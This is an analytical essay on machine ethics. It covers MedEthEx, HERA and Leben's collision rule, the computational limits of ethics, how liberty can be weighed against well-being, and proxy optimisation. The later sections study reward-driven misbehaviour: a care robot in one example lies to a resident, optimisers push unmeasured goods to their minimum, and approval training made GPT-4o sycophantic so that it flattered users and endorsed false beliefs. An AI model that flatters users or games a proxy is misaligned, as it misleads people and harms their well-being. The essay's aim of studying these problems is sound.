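*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers whose patients refuse treatment. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other fields. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) described a robot called Immanuel, programmed with several moral principles, and *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) used a theorem prover to apply Kant's ethics. *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposed a rule for driverless cars that can't avoid a collision. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) described a small robot designed to keep others from falling into a hole.

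| Program | Rule | Inputs | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | A learned rule for when to accept a patient's refusal | Scores for three duties | Ethicists in training, health workers in use |
| GenEth | Learned rules of the same form for other choices | Relevant features and a score for each | Ethicists |
| HERA | Utilitarianism, a Pareto principle and the principle of double effect | Actions, their effects, utilities and intentions | The researchers |
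| *Automated Kantian Ethics* | Whether everyone could act on the same principle | A formal statement of the act, its circumstances and its goal, plus background facts | Whoever runs the prover |
| Leben's algorithm | Make the lowest chance of survival as high as possible | Each person's chance of survival in each possible collision | Leben, in the examples; a real car would have to estimate them |
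| Winfield's robot | Prevent the most dangerous predicted outcome | Predicted paths and danger scores | The robot predicted the paths; its designers supplied the map and the scores |

A health worker using MedEthEx can accept a patient's refusal or try again to change his mind. With the program's help, she scores each action from −2 to +2 on preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting his autonomy. The program derived a rule from four cases with answers that reflected ethicists' views, and the rule covers all 18 possible cases of this kind. The rule is to try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive him of a large improvement in his life.

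In one of the four cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1 on the three duties, while accepting scores −2, −2 and +2, and the right answer is to accept. But the last +2 applies only if the health worker believes his decision is fully autonomous. If she doubts this, the score is +1 and the program's recommendation is to try again. To choose between +1 and +2, she has to judge, without the program's help, whether he understands his situation, whether anyone is putting pressure on him, and whether pain or irrational fear is affecting him. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged the problem, and one of their reasons for building an adviser rather than an independent machine was that people could supply the data.

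GenEth helps people find missing inputs. If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and they must name a further feature or use a finer scale. However, it cannot check whether a score is sensible. In Anderson and Anderson's driving examples, preventing imminent harm scores +2 when a lone driver is braking for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, but only +1 when the car is about to hit a pedestrian.

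In one of HERA's examples, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he exercises and becomes healthy. Lindner and colleagues set the value of his false belief at −1, good health at +5 and poor health at −5. Lying therefore totals 4 and not lying −5, so utilitarianism requires the lie. The principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but never as a means, forbids the lie because his false belief is the means of getting him to exercise.

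Both verdicts follow from the inputs, but the researchers had already decided that Mr Smith would believe the robot, that he would then exercise, that exercise would make him healthy, and that a false belief is a fifth as bad as poor health. If they had rated the false belief below −10, utilitarianism would have forbidden the lie too. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that such a robot can't revise its causal model when it learns something new. Someone also has to enter even elementary facts by hand. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) describes a smart home that uses HERA's method, and its model has to include the fact that the lights will be on if someone turns them on.

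A single input can also depend on a disputed philosophical question. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) extends HERA with Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Roughly, the program forbids an action that uses someone who doesn't benefit from its goal. It forbids Bob, who is in great pain, from killing himself, because the model doesn't list his death as good for him, but it lets him have a leg amputated to save his life, because the model lists survival as good for him. If the modeller thought death would be a mercy and listed it as good for him, the same formula would permit the suicide.

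People carried out the first three of the four steps from observation to verdict for both MedEthEx and HERA. HERA's programmers also wrote the rules for the fourth step, while MedEthEx learned its rule from cases that people had already scored and decided.

Leben's algorithm would leave more to the car, which would have to estimate everyone's chance of survival in the moment before a crash. The algorithm then applies maximin to those chances. Geoff Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that this gives too much weight to whoever is worst off. Suppose one person has a 1 per cent chance of surviving if the car swerves left, and nine others each have a 99 per cent chance. If it swerves right, the first person has a 2 per cent chance and the others each have a 3 per cent chance. The algorithm steers right, and nearly everyone dies. The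 algorithm is also very sensitive to errors in the data. Its choice here depends on the difference between a 1 per cent and a 2 per cent chance, which no car could reliably detect.

Winfield's robot did make its own predictions. Every half-second it simulated the results of different moves, and it intervened when another robot, standing in for a person, was heading for the hole. This worked well with one such robot. With two, it sometimes kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither, though it could have saved one by sticking to its first choice.

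### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

HERA's examples assume that each action has a known result. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, built a planner that chooses a series of actions when their results are uncertain and several moral theories may apply. Each theory draws on a *moral consideration*, which has five parts:

1. a type of information, such as a number or a yes or no;
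2. a function that extracts this information from each step of a plan, given the situation before it, the action and the situation after it;
3. a function that combines the information with probabilities to estimate what is still to come;
4. a ranking of the possible values, from better to worse;
5. a test of whether two values are close enough to count as the same.

The second part does much the same job as Fleurbaey's data filter, because it discards everything that the theory treats as irrelevant.

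In the worked problem, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house. A delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. With each death valued at −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. A second theory forbids theft absolutely. Under it, an action either counts as theft or doesn't, and any chance of theft is enough for it to count.

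The planner compares plans using *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which we imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. According to a given theory, we have reason to regret the decision if another plan could have led to a better outcome and was already the better choice before the outcome was known. A utilitarian has reason for regret if Hal waits and dies, but not if he steals the insulin and both people die, because stealing was the better choice beforehand. For each theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the regrettable outcomes, and it selects the plan with the lowest total.

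Suppose the planner compares only two plans, stealing now and waiting for both hours. On the utilitarian theory alone, stealing scores 0 and waiting scores 0.84, so Hal should steal. If the ban on theft ranks equally with that theory, every outcome of stealing is regrettable, because Hal could have avoided the theft by waiting. Stealing then scores at least 1 and waiting still scores 0.84, so the planner recommends waiting, although Hal will probably die. The planner does not rank the theories itself, but the people who approve the system, such as its owners or regulators, can prevent this result by ranking the utilitarian theory above the ban.

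Kolker and colleagues also tested a larger version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal might be caught on the way or leave money for Carla. The planner chose theft when Hal's life and Carla's had equal rank, but had Hal wait when Carla's life came first. Adding the ban on theft at equal rank didn't change the plan this time, probably because Hal now usually dies or is caught before he can take the insulin, so few outcomes involve a theft.

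Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, so the robot would have time for a calculation of this size. But the researchers made up the probabilities. A real neighbour wouldn't know that taking the insulin gave Carla a 15 per cent chance of being the only one to die. The time and memory the planner needs will also probably grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems.

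### Problems too large to solve exactly

This growth isn't limited to one planner. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined how hard it would be for any computer to solve the problems that arise in applying moral theories. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or cube, and *intractable* if the number grows faster, for example by doubling with each added item.

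Suppose a consequentialist has to choose which of *n* actions to perform, each at most once, and an oracle instantly gives the exact moral value of any combination. Finding the best combination still takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, because the value of a combination need not be the sum of its actions' values. If the order of the actions matters too, it takes on the order of *n*! steps (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1).

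With four actions, there are 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. At a billion checks per second, checking every combination of 50 actions would take 13 days, and 60 actions would take about 37 years. If order matters, 20 actions would take about 210 years. The difficulty is that actions affect one another. If their values added up, the consequentialist could consider each action separately and perform all the good ones. If nobody could perform more than two actions, the number of plans would grow only with the square of *n*.

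Real agents have no oracle, so they must also work out what causes what. A common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. Approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. When an agent can observe only part of its situation and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best plan is *undecidable*, so no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Stenseke also finds serious difficulties for rule-following and for learning to be virtuous, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

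These results describe the hardest cases, and many practical problems are much easier. When each event depends only on the one before, the calculation is quick even for a long chain of events. The robot at the door has only three actions to compare tonight, so the number of actions doesn't prevent it from finding the right one. But if it has to plan every night of the coming year together, three choices a night make 3³⁶⁵ plans, a number with 175 digits, which is too many to compare one by one.

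### How many people, and how far ahead

A robot with limited computing power has to leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe the choice as one between *breadth* and *depth*. Breadth, *b*, is the number of individuals or groups that an agent distinguishes plus the number of connections between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences. In their simplest model, the cost of a judgement must stay within a budget *B*:

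*αb* + *βbH*^*p* ≤ *B*

The first term measures the resources needed to represent everyone, and the second measures the resources needed to follow what happens to them. The constants *α* and *β* are positive, and *p* is at least 1. If all three are 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with a breadth of 40 it can look only 2 steps ahead.

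Looking too few steps ahead, or distinguishing too little between people, can lead to a bad decision. In an example from Kanwal and colleagues, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation in a network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector as well. If it looks two steps ahead, punishing all three seems better (−0.09 against −0.30). If it looks ten steps ahead, punishing all three seems worse (−0.72 against −0.58), because resentment has had time to spread. In the long run, punishing all three has a value of −0.96, against −0.63 for punishing the extremists alone. The short-sighted choice is therefore worse by about 0.32, which Kanwal and colleagues call its *moral regret*. A moderator that groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks, because it has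 to treat all three alike.

At the locked door, a robot that considers only the resident can look further ahead than one that also considers her daughter, the neighbours and the care company's other clients. It might foresee that if it refuses every night, the resident will walk less and become frailer, and so be more likely to fall, but it would miss the daughter's exhaustion.

Kanwal and colleagues then treat moral theories as different ways of allocating the budget. In their model, utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, contractualists consider the objections of a few people in great depth, and deontologists save effort by excluding some actions from the start. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and few deontologists would accept the one of deontology. The model assumes that there is a correct total of welfare and that every theory is a way of approximating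 it. A rule against locking people in is then only a shortcut, much as Ng thinks. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be locked in will reject that assumption. The cost formula is also an assumption made for convenience, not a measurement of how people or machines reason.

### Approximation is enough for people

Defenders of moral machines can reply that people don't solve these problems exactly either. A nurse deciding whether to open a door doesn't compare every possible plan for the night. She follows habits and rules of thumb, considers a few likely consequences and acts, and we still call some nurses' decisions good. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick intended the utilitarian principle as a standard for judging decisions, not as a strict procedure for making them.

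Stenseke replies that someone has to decide how close an approximation must come to the best plan, and that this is itself a moral question. If the best plan is worth 100 and the best approximation is worth 50, the difference could be somebody's life. Stenseke adds that many real problems lack the regular structure that efficient approximation methods rely on, so there may be no guarantee that an approximation will come within any given distance of the best answer.

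The reply nevertheless seems right, though incomplete. If being unable to find the best plan disqualified a machine from making moral decisions, it would disqualify people too. But we can tolerate a nurse's errors partly because other nurses will make different ones, and because she can often tell when a problem is beyond her ability. If the same program runs in 10,000 homes, a bad approximation will cause the same error wherever the same circumstances occur. We therefore need to test such a program on the situations it will face, whether or not anyone can prove how close it comes to the best answer.

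### What language models have changed

Language models have removed much of the labour that the early programs required. Programmers no longer have to enter facts such as that lights come on when someone turns them on, that icy steps are slippery, or that a driver speeding towards a hospital may have a sick passenger. A current model can take an ordinary description of a situation, list its likely consequences and suggest which facts to check. HERA's designers had to write a new causal model for each dilemma, whereas a language model can draft one in seconds. The draft may contain mistakes, but a person can correct them.

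This background knowledge covers only what usually happens, though. It doesn't include whether there is ice on this step tonight, whether the resident signed a care plan, or whether she withdrew her consent last week. The robot has to observe such facts, look them up or ask someone.

The robot can misread what it observes. Ice on a dark step can look like water, and the robot will meet the resident at the door on many nights, when the light and the resident's clothes will vary. Even if it reads the scene correctly on 99 nights out of 100, it will make three or four mistakes a year.

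The danger with a missing fact is that a model will make one up. A guess about consent goes into the rule in the same form as a fact, and nothing prompts a robot that has made up a care plan to ask anyone about it.

A care plan from soon after the resident's diagnosis may also be genuine but out of date. The robot can read its date instantly, but to find out whether she still agrees with the plan, someone has to talk to her, preferably in the daytime and before she is standing at the door.

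## Whether the inputs can be weighed together, and what happens to those left out

Suppose a nurse has now talked to the resident in the daytime, and the robot has the information that the resident no longer agrees with her care plan, along with good estimates of how well off she and her daughter would be with the door locked and with it unlocked. The robot still has to weigh an infringement of the resident's liberty against a gain in well-being.

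The simplest method is to add points for liberty to the total well-being. Suppose the resident's well-being is 4 with the door locked and 6 with it unlocked, while that of her daughter, who worries, is 8 with it locked and 4 with it unlocked. The totals are 12 for locking and 10 for unlocking. If respecting the resident's liberty is worth 3 points, unlocking scores higher, by 13 to 12. But the unit of well-being is arbitrary, so we can double all four numbers without changing any facts. The totals are then 24 and 20, and unlocking scores lower, by 23 to 24, even with its 3 points.

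We could double the points for liberty too, but only if we knew how much well-being the original 3 points stood for. In Roberts's example of a rule that adds such points, we can measure well-being against an independent yardstick. Money might serve as one, since an official who prices a point of life satisfaction at £13,000 could also price a night behind a locked door.

### Weighing without a yardstick

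Roberts also worked out which rules are possible without a yardstick. Such a rule must still handle every case, and its ranking of two states must depend only on facts about those two. It needn't follow unanimous preferences, but it mustn't count well-being as bad. It can rank every state that respects liberty above every state that doesn't, whatever anyone's well-being. Otherwise, liberty can affect the ranking only by changing how much each person's well-being counts.

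For example, when the door is locked, the robot might give the resident's well-being a weight of 0.7 and her daughter's 0.3, because the lock confines only the resident. When the door is unlocked, it might weight them equally. With the original numbers, locking scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 and unlocking scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, so locking ranks slightly higher.

If we can compare the two women's gains and losses but can't tell which of them is better off, adding 10 to both of the daughter's numbers changes no fact. Yet it reverses the ranking, since locking now scores 8.2 and unlocking scores 10. To avoid such reversals, the robot would have to use the same weights whether or not the door is locked, and liberty would then have no effect on the ranking. If we can also tell which woman is better off, we may add a constant only to both women's numbers at once. Each pair of weights adds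 up to 1, so the scores for locking and unlocking then rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

Roberts showed that facts about well-being and other facts can't be combined in one ranking unless levels of well-being are comparable. If we can compare only levels, a rule might judge a coercive state by its worst-off member and a free state by its median member.

These are odd ways to value liberty. If both women were at 6 with the door locked and at 5.9 with it unlocked, the weights would make no difference and the robot would lock the door. If the resident were the only person affected, her liberty would have to outweigh either every gain in her well-being or none. The theorem means that someone has to set an exchange rate between liberty and well-being. Weighing them is still possible, since we can estimate richer comparisons from facts such as income and health.

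### Absolute rights and small risks

Giving rights strict priority avoids the need for an exchange rate. Cote argues that this works only if we know what our actions will lead to. When we don't, the natural extension is a rule against any action that might infringe somebody's rights when an available alternative certainly wouldn't. Nozick's own remarks on acting without full knowledge support such a rule.

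Suppose that at 2 a.m. the robot finds a man pulling the resident towards the street. There is a 99 per cent chance that he is attacking her and a 1 per cent chance that he is a paramedic, whom the robot would have no right to detain. The robot might infringe an innocent man's rights if it blocks his way, but it certainly infringes nobody's rights if it stands by, although he may be infringing the resident's. The strict rule therefore requires it to stand by, and would do so even if the chance that he was innocent were one in a billion.

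Cote's examples are punishment and self-defence. Even the best courts sometimes convict innocent people, and someone who pushes an attacker away may accidentally send him through a window. Doing nothing carries no such risk, so under the strict rule hardly anyone could permissibly enforce a right. Nozick accepts punishment by a fair and reliable procedure, which contradicts the rule.

The strict rule can also lead to inconsistent plans. Cote adapts a well-known puzzle about choice under risk, which works like drawing one ticket from 100:

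| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | Rights infringed | No infringement | No infringement |
| Bold plan | Rights infringed | Rights infringed | No infringement, and everyone much better off |

Neither plan is certain to respect everyone's rights, so the rule doesn't exclude either. If everybody prefers the bold plan, the robot should presumably adopt it. But if it then learns that the ticket is above 89, the cautious plan becomes certain to respect rights and the rule requires it to switch. A robot that didn't foresee this would turn down a small reward for committing itself to the cautious plan, and then follow that plan anyway. A robot that looks ahead can avoid this problem, but Cote points to results showing that such planners have others, such as sometimes accepting a loss to avoid useful information that they could have for nothing.

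An absolutist might instead forbid only actions whose risk of infringing a right is above some limit, such as 1 per cent. But 200 independent actions that each carry a 1 per cent risk have about an 87 per cent chance of infringing at least one right. The limit would therefore permit each action separately but forbid a policy of performing all 200. This is a problem for a company whose robots make the same decision in thousands of homes.

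Another way to weaken the view is to treat rights as absolute only when the outcome is certain. Cote replies that the usual reasons for absolute rights, such as respect for persons, do not support this distinction. If the value of having enforceable rights can justify risking an infringement, it is hard to see why other important values could never justify an infringement that is certain to occur.

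Cote's moderate rule gives each action the score

*V* = sum, over everything that might happen, of probability × (*W* − *γD*)

*W* is the value of the outcome apart from rights, *D* is how far the agent's action disrespects rights, and *γ* is the weight given to rights. Suppose stopping an attacker is worth 10, blocking a paramedic has a *W* of −1 and a *D* of 1, and standing by scores 0. If *γ* is 20 and the man is 99 per cent likely to be an attacker, blocking him scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1 − 20) = 9.69, so the robot should block him. If the chance that he is an attacker were only 50 per cent, blocking him would score −5.5 and the robot should hold back. Counting the attack as an infringement of the resident's rights would strengthen the case for blocking him.

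Critics object that any value of *γ* is arbitrary. Cote partly agrees. If we know only that it is wrong to sacrifice one innocent person to save five but permissible to do so to save 20, a law that draws the line at 15 is to some extent a convention. But Cote replies that utilitarians have the same difficulty when they weigh a longer life against a better one. This reply is fair, though the rule also needs a common scale for rights and *W*, which strict priority does not. Halving the unit of *W*, which doubles all its values, would halve the relative importance of rights unless *γ* were also doubled.

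### Leaving some pairs unranked

Designers who can't agree on *γ* may still agree on a range for it. The robot can then rank one action above another only if it scores higher at every value in the range. Sen used this method for uncertain comparisons of well-being, and it works equally well here. Suppose the designers agree that *γ* lies between 1 and 4:

| Action | *W* | *D* | Score if *γ* = 1 | Score if *γ* = 4 |
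|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the door locked | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Unlock it and go with her | 11 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Unlock it and stay behind | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Going with her is best throughout the range, so the robot can act even though its designers still disagree. The other two actions can't be ranked against each other, because locking the door is better than staying behind if *γ* is below 2 and worse if it is above 2.

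If the robot couldn't leave the house, it would have to choose between those two, and it would need a fallback. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, list three for the similar case in which none of a machine's options counts as permissible: choosing the least objectionable one, asking a person, or putting off the decision. Putting it off would not be neutral at the locked door, since the resident can't get out while the robot waits.

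### Values, uncertain facts and votes

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three tasks that people often confuse: combining the values at stake, combining the possibilities when facts are uncertain, and combining the views of different people. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War.

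In their simplified version, removing the post has one point in its favour, protecting children, and one against, suppressing a historical document. Leaving it up has two in its favour, since the picture is historically important and in the public domain, and one against, the nudity. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, the program may leave the post up but may not remove it. If a single point against an option rules it out, the program may do neither. It might also be uncertain who will see the post, and the program's users might disagree about what it should do.

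Many developers hope to avoid disputes about values by collecting and combining people's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik object that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, because someone still has to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and which voting procedure to use. These decisions become hard to see if a model learns from the combined preferences.

Suppose that in a poll of 100 people, 60 say the robot should keep the door locked, but 30 of those say so only because they believe the step is icy. The robot can see that it is dry. If it follows the poll, it keeps the door locked. If it asks people only how to weigh liberty against the risk of a fall, and relies on its own observations for the facts, 70 of the 100 would have it open the door. The usual preference data for training chatbots have the same defect as the poll, because they mix people's values with their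 factual beliefs.

It may also be wrong for a majority to decide the matter. Baum and Slavkovik mention someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block nude pictures, whatever other users think. Similarly, the resident's view about her own front door may deserve more weight than one vote in a hundred.

Baum and Slavkovik give a formula that covers uncertainty about morality as well as about facts. It multiplies the value each moral view assigns to an action by the probability that the view is correct, then adds up the results. But doubling all of a view's numbers would double its influence on the total without changing the view's own verdicts. The formula therefore requires comparisons between moral views, much like the comparisons between people that utilitarians need.

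### What happens to an input that is left out

Even a good method can weigh only the inputs a machine receives. Suppose a robot has ten hours a day to spend on the resident. It spends *w* hours on her comfort and *f* hours on taking her where she wants to go, so *w* + *f* = 10. The true value of its work is √(*w* × *f*), but the care company records only *w* and sets the robot to increase it.

| *w* (measured) | *f* (not measured) | True value |
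|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the true value rises along with the measured one, so the company has good reason to think the measure works. After *w* reaches 5, each further hour of comfort lowers the true value. By the end, the robot has a perfect score even though the resident never goes out.

In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people value several goods, more of any good is better, and every good uses up some shared resource. A machine maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these goods. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every good missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce that good a little, use the freed resources to increase a good in the proxy, and improve its score.

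That needn't be a disaster. If the law guaranteed the resident four hours a day to go where she liked, the robot would stop at *w* = 6 and *f* = 4. The true value would be about 4.9, higher than at the start.

Their main theorem identifies when the result is certain to be bad. It has two conditions:

1. However low a level of value we name, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level.
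2. At least one good missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

Under these conditions, continued optimisation of any such proxy eventually takes the true value below whatever level we named, no matter how the machine goes about it. (In the example, the loss stops at 0 because hours can't be negative.)

The first condition typically holds when each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. It fails if one good can fully replace another. If the true value were *w* + *f*, it would stay at 10 no matter how the robot divided its time, and leaving out *f* would do no harm.

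Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. The total value of all four goods rises at first and then falls. In their simulation, the same happened with every other pair.

Several measures would weaken this conclusion. Most obviously, the company could stop the robot early, since any *w* between 2 and 8 leaves the resident at least as well off as she was. It could also forbid the robot to change anything the robot doesn't measure. Improvements in the proxy would then be real improvements, but the robot would need some way to recognise and protect goods that nobody has listed. In the example, this rule would also prevent any improvement, because every extra hour of comfort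 has to be taken from *f*.

The company could instead update the proxy. At *w* = 2, a little more time on comfort is worth four times as much as the same time on outings, so the robot should increase comfort. At *w* = 5 the two are worth the same, so the company should tell the robot to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision can guarantee improvement if the proxy always contains the goods that currently matter most, the machine doesn't waste resources, it changes things slowly enough for people to react, and people can still change the proxy. The method depends on somebody noticing that the resident goes out less, which is difficult if nobody records it.

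Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion without dividing value into separate goods. They consider a machine whose fixed objective scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable machine causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A machine that acts at random is safe in their model, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. For example, if a program submitted random code to the operators of an electricity grid, they would probably never accept any of it.

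They also prove that limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as stopping at *w* = 5 does. Their result covers objectives learned from human feedback, but only if nobody corrects the objective along the way. It doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as a fixed rule against locking people in.

### Approval in place of well-being

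Chatbot companies can't easily measure whether a conversation helped the user, but they can record whether the user liked it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

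One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. So the model's training had given honesty too little weight compared with approval, rather than leaving it out altogether, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

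Like the training, the tests that could have delayed the release did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let such qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

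Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes this problem worse. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power (*k* × the answer's reward), where *k* measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot agrees 40 per cent of the time and corrects the user 60 per cent of the time. If agreeing gets a reward of 1 and correcting gets 0.5, the trained chatbot will agree about 64 per cent of the time when *k* is 2, and about 83 per cent when *k* is 4. If correcting got the higher reward, training would make agreement rarer. If the original chatbot never agreed with false beliefs, the trained one wouldn't either.

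Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the models' behaviour in every setup tested. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty brings a missing consideration back into the reward, but developers can use it only if they know that agreement is the problem and can detect it.

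Approval is an unreliable guide in real conversations too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could lead people to hold false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

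The best evidence that approval and well-being can move in opposite directions comes from a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Every other day, some participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot that supported their views, and others with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. The sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were less satisfied with those interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

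The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory before they began, so the finding needs replicating. The preference for sycophancy is clearer. When another 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. People rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly throughout the three weeks, so ratings after each conversation wouldn't have revealed the drop in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drop only because they also asked about the rest of the participants' social lives.
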